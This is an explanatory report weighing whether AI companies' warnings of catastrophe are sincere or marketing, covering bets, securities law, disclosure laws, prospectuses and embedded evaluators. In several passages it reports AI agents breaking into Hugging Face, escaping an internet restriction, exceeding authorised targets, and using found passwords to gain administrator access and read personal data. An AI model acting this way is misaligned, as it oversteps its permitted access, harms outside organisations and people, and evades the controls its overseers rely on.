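Many critics think that money explains warnings of extinction better than belief does. They often use the word criti-hype, but Lee Vinsel coined it mainly for critics who accept a technology's inflated claims and turn them into dangers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses his essay on such critics. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who denounce technology's harms then choose to study the latest fashionable invention, which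 hardly anyone uses yet. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to companies that criticise themselves to look powerful.

There is a serious argument that AI companies benefit from warning about the dangers of their own products. Newspapers repeat the warnings for free, which also spreads the message that the products are powerful. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have spread so well in the media. Warnings also make the speaker seem honest. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites research since the 1940s showing that people can persuade an audience better by admitting weaknesses in their case. A company that calls for regulation may also hope for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

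Olson points out that Anthropic issued its warning about Mythos while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that outsiders could hardly tell how exaggerated the warning was without access to the model. She objects more firmly to predictions of mass unemployment, citing a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firms in the past three years. The survey is good evidence that these job losses had not yet happened, but weaker evidence about what will happen by 2030.

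Jones is less careful. He writes that predictions of lost control have not come true, but his essay appeared in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He also says there is no evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has published figures that are weak evidence of it. Jones calls the existential threat "very real", so even he does not conclude from the marketing that there is nothing to fear.

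### Comparing the argument with the record

Concern about the dangers of AI began long before today's AI companies had products to sell, so marketing cannot explain where the idea came from, though it may explain why companies repeat it so often. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to be kept under control. Yudkowsky was warning about AI before any of today's leading AI companies existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

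A commercial motive also doesn't predict whether a company will warn about AI or offer reassurance. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen invests heavily in AI and has called the deaths that slower development would cause "a form of murder", as Belsunces Gonçalves notes. Meta sold AI for years while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, ridiculed fears of extinction. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he profits from AI should discount Andreessen's reassurances for the same reason.

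People who sell nothing should be less inclined to exaggerate the danger, and some have been willing to lose money to say what they think. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them back. Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he went before his shares had vested. Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up much less when he left Google in 2023, aged 75.

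These resignations are strong evidence that the speakers were sincere, but weaker evidence that the danger is real. Jones reasonably objects that Coxon gave few details of how the catastrophe would happen. Fame and new careers can also make up for part of what the speakers lost by resigning. The few employees who resign in alarm do not represent the many who stay, though some of those who stayed share the fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans in roughly the next ten years.

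Pauses by companies are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in training its latest models for release and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and their use of tools. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

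A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to delay its best products, but OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back. Businesses do not want an agent that ignores its limits. The pauses also followed embarrassing failures, when a US senator was already investigating the company, and carrying on might have harmed it more than pausing. The news apparently did not frighten investors. The day after Reuters' report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI takes some failures seriously, but they are weak evidence about whether its leaders expect human extinction.

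Anthropic's record gives critics their best evidence. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals are close is easy to make, because that is when keeping it would be hardest.

Yet a sincere leader might have made the same change. If Amodei believes that AI is coming anyway and that his rivals are less careful, he would expect stopping alone only to give them the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that treats safety as marketing would weaken such a promise 80% of the time, and a sincere one in a close race would do so 50% of the time. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the marketing explanation at about 62% (0.8/1.3). Behaviour that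 fits both explanations should therefore not change anyone's mind very much.

### Why sincerity and profit can go together

Leaders can both believe their warnings and profit from them, though critics and defenders often argue as if only one could be true. Jasmine Sun is a journalist who has attended Silicon Valley's parties and conferences and spoken to AI researchers off the record. Introducing an interview with Sun, Zershaaneh Qureshi says some of these researchers think their technology might kill everyone, but are building it anyway. A person can do this if they think that somebody will build it regardless, that the benefits justify the risk, or that their own work makes a bad outcome less likely.

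Selection can produce the same result without any calculation. If a hundred people hold different sincere opinions about AI, those who think it will change everything are more likely to start a company, attract ambitious staff and interest investors who want enormous returns. After ten years, the remaining leaders would mostly hold beliefs that help raise money, even though none of them adopted those beliefs for that purpose.

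Sincere people can still mislead by choosing which of their beliefs to announce. A leader who fears human extinction may discuss it at length on television and say little about a fault in this month's product. Outsiders can learn more from warnings that would hurt sales than from warnings that make the product sound powerful. An example of the first kind is OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised targets in tests.

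A statement should persuade people less when the speaker has a motive to make it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger exists. If an independent scientist would announce the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, the announcement should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. The same announcement from a company head who would make it 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not, should raise the estimate only to about 14%. If the company head were equally likely to make it either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

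The warning does not lower the estimate of the danger in any of these cases. The company's motive is a reason to disregard its warning, but not to conclude that the danger is unreal. Tobacco companies' obvious motive to deny that smoking caused cancer made their denials worthless as evidence, but it took studies of smokers to show that the denials were false.

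## Bets, corrections, courts and disclosure laws as checks

Bets, public corrections, lawsuits and disclosure laws can all penalise exaggeration, which helps offset a leader's motive to exaggerate. But leaders can ignore some of these checks without consequence, and the ones with serious penalties cover only certain kinds of statement.

### Bets on what AI will do

Gary Marcus has tried at least three times to get Musk to bet on his AI forecasts. After Musk tweeted in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged him to bet on it. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, which an investor proposed raising to $10 million, according to *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* (Marcus). Marcus offered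 another $1 million bet after Musk's August 2026 forecast about digital work. Musk replied to neither of the million-dollar offers, according to *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026).

Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes, since people ignore strangers' bets for many reasons. Accepting would also have cost him almost nothing. If a bold forecast adds 0.1% to the value of a $200 billion shareholding, the owner gains $200 million, which is 200 times the stake Marcus proposed.

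Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. A panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

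The odds show how confident Brundage had to be. If *p* is the chance that he wins, he breaks even when

*p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000

which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Anyone who cared only about the money would take his side only at a higher probability than that. Marcus's side reveals much less, because it is a good bet for anyone who puts Brundage's chance below 91%. Marcus and Brundage add that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and "do not indicate a lack of confidence" on Marcus's part.

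Three of the tasks are to write a Pulitzer-level book, write an Oscar-level screenplay, and make a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The other seven include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and translating any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Even if AI did all seven, Brundage would lose unless it also did one of the first three. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that AI had disappointed.

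In January 2025 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability he should expect to lose about $16,000. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved so far at "approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, and his count looks harsh on mathematical proofs, given how many computer-checked proofs OpenAI published the following month. But the task requires a model to formalise any proof, so a model that can formalise many may still fail it.

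Sceptics make losing bets too. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt pays $5,000 if the AI market has not crashed by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if it has, so he breaks even at a probability of 5/(5 + 25), or 16.7%. A crash requires two of three events, including annual revenue in 2025 or 2026 below $1.6 billion at OpenAI or below $400 million at Anthropic. Remmelt will almost certainly lose, because Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI's revenue is also far above its threshold.

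### Why extinction bets need payment in advance

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so the other side has to pay first, as Caplan did in his bet with Yudkowsky. The bet then works like a loan, which the person who predicted extinction repays only if humanity survives.

Suppose a sceptic pays a believer in extinction risk $1,000 today, and the believer owes $2,000 in five years if people are still alive. The believer could instead borrow $1,000 from a bank at 5% interest and owe $1,276 after five years, which the bank could not collect after an extinction either. The bet therefore looks worse for the believer than the loan, however likely extinction is, because the believer repays more if people survive.

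If $1,000 today is worth as much to the believer as $1,276 in five years, the bet is worth taking when the expected repayment, (1 − *p*) × $2,000, is less than $1,276, where *p* is the chance of extinction. This requires *p* to be above about 36%. But someone who expects to die within five years would also value money today more highly, and someone who can't get a bank loan might accept these terms without expecting extinction. The sceptic also has to trust that the believer will still have the money to repay. For these reasons, extinction bets tend to be small and reveal beliefs only roughly.

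### Corrections

A public correction does some damage to the speaker's reputation, but usually only if someone notices the mistake. Bloom quickly discredited Weil's announcement about the Erdős problems because he could check it against his own records, whereas multifoliaterose corrected the posts about the Singularity Institute after talking to someone who worked there.

Leaders can usually avoid correcting a forecast by issuing a new one. Marcus complains that Musk moved his forecast from 2025 to 2027 and that most journalists report such dates without mentioning the earlier ones. He names a few exceptions, including Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, who challenged Musk in an interview. Such challenges have not made Musk's forecasts noticeably more cautious.

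### How securities law treats boasts and forecasts

Investors in the United States can sue over a false or misleading statement only if it concerns something a reasonable investor would consider important. Courts dismiss claims over *puffery*, boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is probably puffery. A statement that a model scored 98% on a named test is not, because it is specific and checkable.

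The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts separate protection. Investors who sue a public company over a forward-looking statement generally lose if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. "We will have a million robotaxis next year" can qualify for this protection, but "our cars already drive themselves" cannot because it describes the present. Congress wanted companies to share their plans without facing a lawsuit every time a plan failed. The protection does not cover initial share offerings, companies that have not gone public, or cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings.

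Opinions fall in between. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts showing that it had much less support than a reader would assume. This test is close to this report's definition of overclaiming, which also depends on the speaker's evidence rather than the outcome.

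### The SEC's cases and Tesla's

The SEC's first cases about exaggerated use of AI concerned present facts rather than predictions, so it could compare what firms advertised with what they ran. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts, and the SEC found both claims false or misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

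Investors had less success suing over Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed a shareholder suit over his and Tesla's statements on the subject. She ruled that the law protected statements about future plans, and that the shareholders had not adequately shown that other statements were false when Tesla made them.

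Customers have got further by challenging what Tesla said it was selling. In August 2025 another federal judge, Rita Lin, let Californian buyers sue as a group over the company's claims that its cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. She did not decide whether the claims were false.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles challenged the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" because drivers still had to supervise the car. In December 2025 an administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's state licences for 30 days. The department gave Tesla time to change its wording, and in February 2026 it announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the "Full Self-Driving" name. This is the clearest example of a company changing what it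 tells the public because of a threatened legal penalty, in this case the loss of sales in a large market. Tesla changed how it described its current cars, but Musk continued to make forecasts about future ones.

### Promises in Musk v. OpenAI

Founders also promise to behave in certain ways, and these promises usually support a claim to authority. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, it said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, arguing that they had betrayed the charity by building a business inside it.

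The evidence made both sides look less committed to the founding promises than they had sounded in public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in a 2016 email that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI released the email after Musk sued. Brockman wrote in a 2017 diary entry that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because that would be a lie if they changed its form three months later. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports the defence's argument that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company and left after failing to gain control of it.

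On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. The trial therefore did not settle whether anyone had broken a promise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk had three years to claim breach of a charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment. He testified that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he planned to appeal and complained that the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality".

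Time limits on lawsuits protect defendants from stale evidence, but they work badly for promises about AI. A founder can drift away from a commitment over years, and a donor who waits for proof may lose the right to sue. Litigation did let outsiders read hundreds of pages of private messages, which no journalist or donor could have demanded.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have to be more careful in a prospectus than in an interview, because people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement of important fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. The prospectus has a risk section of 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

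Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The corresponding passage of Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but gives no probability. In September, Amodei had also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* presents this warning alongside the prospectus, which describes a similar danger from systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" but gives no timeframe.

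Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while the blogger Mowshowitz, in his close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company plays down the danger considerably. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic went much further in its warnings than other companies do when they sell shares, but not as far as its chief executive does in public.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of what the company's leaders believe. A company can face lawsuits for leaving out a risk and very rarely for including one, so its lawyers have good reason to add more. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the section says little about risks to everyone else. The law requires companies to disclose only what might hurt the shares, and the threat of shareholder lawsuits gives them no reason to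 warn of human extinction, since no shareholders would be alive to sue.

The prospectus is more useful where Anthropic reports past events. For example, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A false account of these incidents would expose the company to serious legal claims.

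Anthropic also hedged its larger promises. In its prospectus, it refers 42 times to its "Company Purpose", developing AI for humanity's benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but adds that "we cannot assure you" of achieving it. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its models to make sure they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats slowing down in the prospectus as something the whole industry must do together, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

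The two positions are compatible only if Anthropic never has to choose between keeping up and being confident in its safety measures. Amodei's pledge also lets the company decide how much time is "necessary", so an outsider could hardly prove that the company had broken it.

Shareholders have little power to hold him to the pledge. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The risk section did not visibly deter buyers, who paid $111.50 a share when trading opened, compared with an offer price of $83.

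No comparison with OpenAI is possible yet. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027.

### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The largest developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety plans. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

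The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company head who sincerely believes that a model is harmless, but never had anyone test it, may fail the second condition.

In practice, the ban is more likely to catch false reassurance than exaggerated alarm. If a company announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests had found that it could, the state's attorney general could compare the announcement with the test results. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would be far harder to challenge, because it concerns AI in general, nobody can show that the right figure is lower, and he could point to colleagues who agree with him. The ban does not cover researchers and non-profit groups that build no models.

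The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and only the largest developers face it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity and the attorney general's demands for documents would probably worry a company more than the fine.

A law that punished every warning that proved wrong would discourage useful warnings. Suppose a leader sees a 10% chance that a new model could help terrorists cause mass deaths, and would owe $1 million if he raised the alarm and the danger turned out not to exist. Speaking up would cost him $900,000 on average and silence would cost him nothing, so he would keep quiet about the kind of unlikely disaster that the public most needs to hear about early. The good-faith exception avoids this problem by making liability depend on what the speaker knew at the time.

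Other lawsuits may still discourage warnings. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs who must prove that a company knew of a danger will quote its leaders' warnings, so lawyers for other companies may advise their clients to say less.

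Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, due from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it described or followed its own rules. They cannot check a prediction about 2035 in the same way, but they could ask what evidence the company had when it made the prediction.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go beyond what these laws require by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models itself, so it stands to gain from such work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims, try to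 confirm or refute each one, and publish what they find. This would make false safety claims much riskier for a company, because people with access to the evidence could contradict them.

Anthropic has moved faster. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

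Accenture does not fit that description well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have significant other business with the laboratories they evaluate. If both evaluations were favourable, METR's would therefore be more persuasive than Accenture's.

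OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He thinks the agreements may satisfy the weaker White House accord that OpenAI signed in September, and he hopes the company will treat them as a first step.

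Outside checks still depend heavily on the companies, as a dispute in October shows. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators learn much less from a company whose staff will not talk to them.
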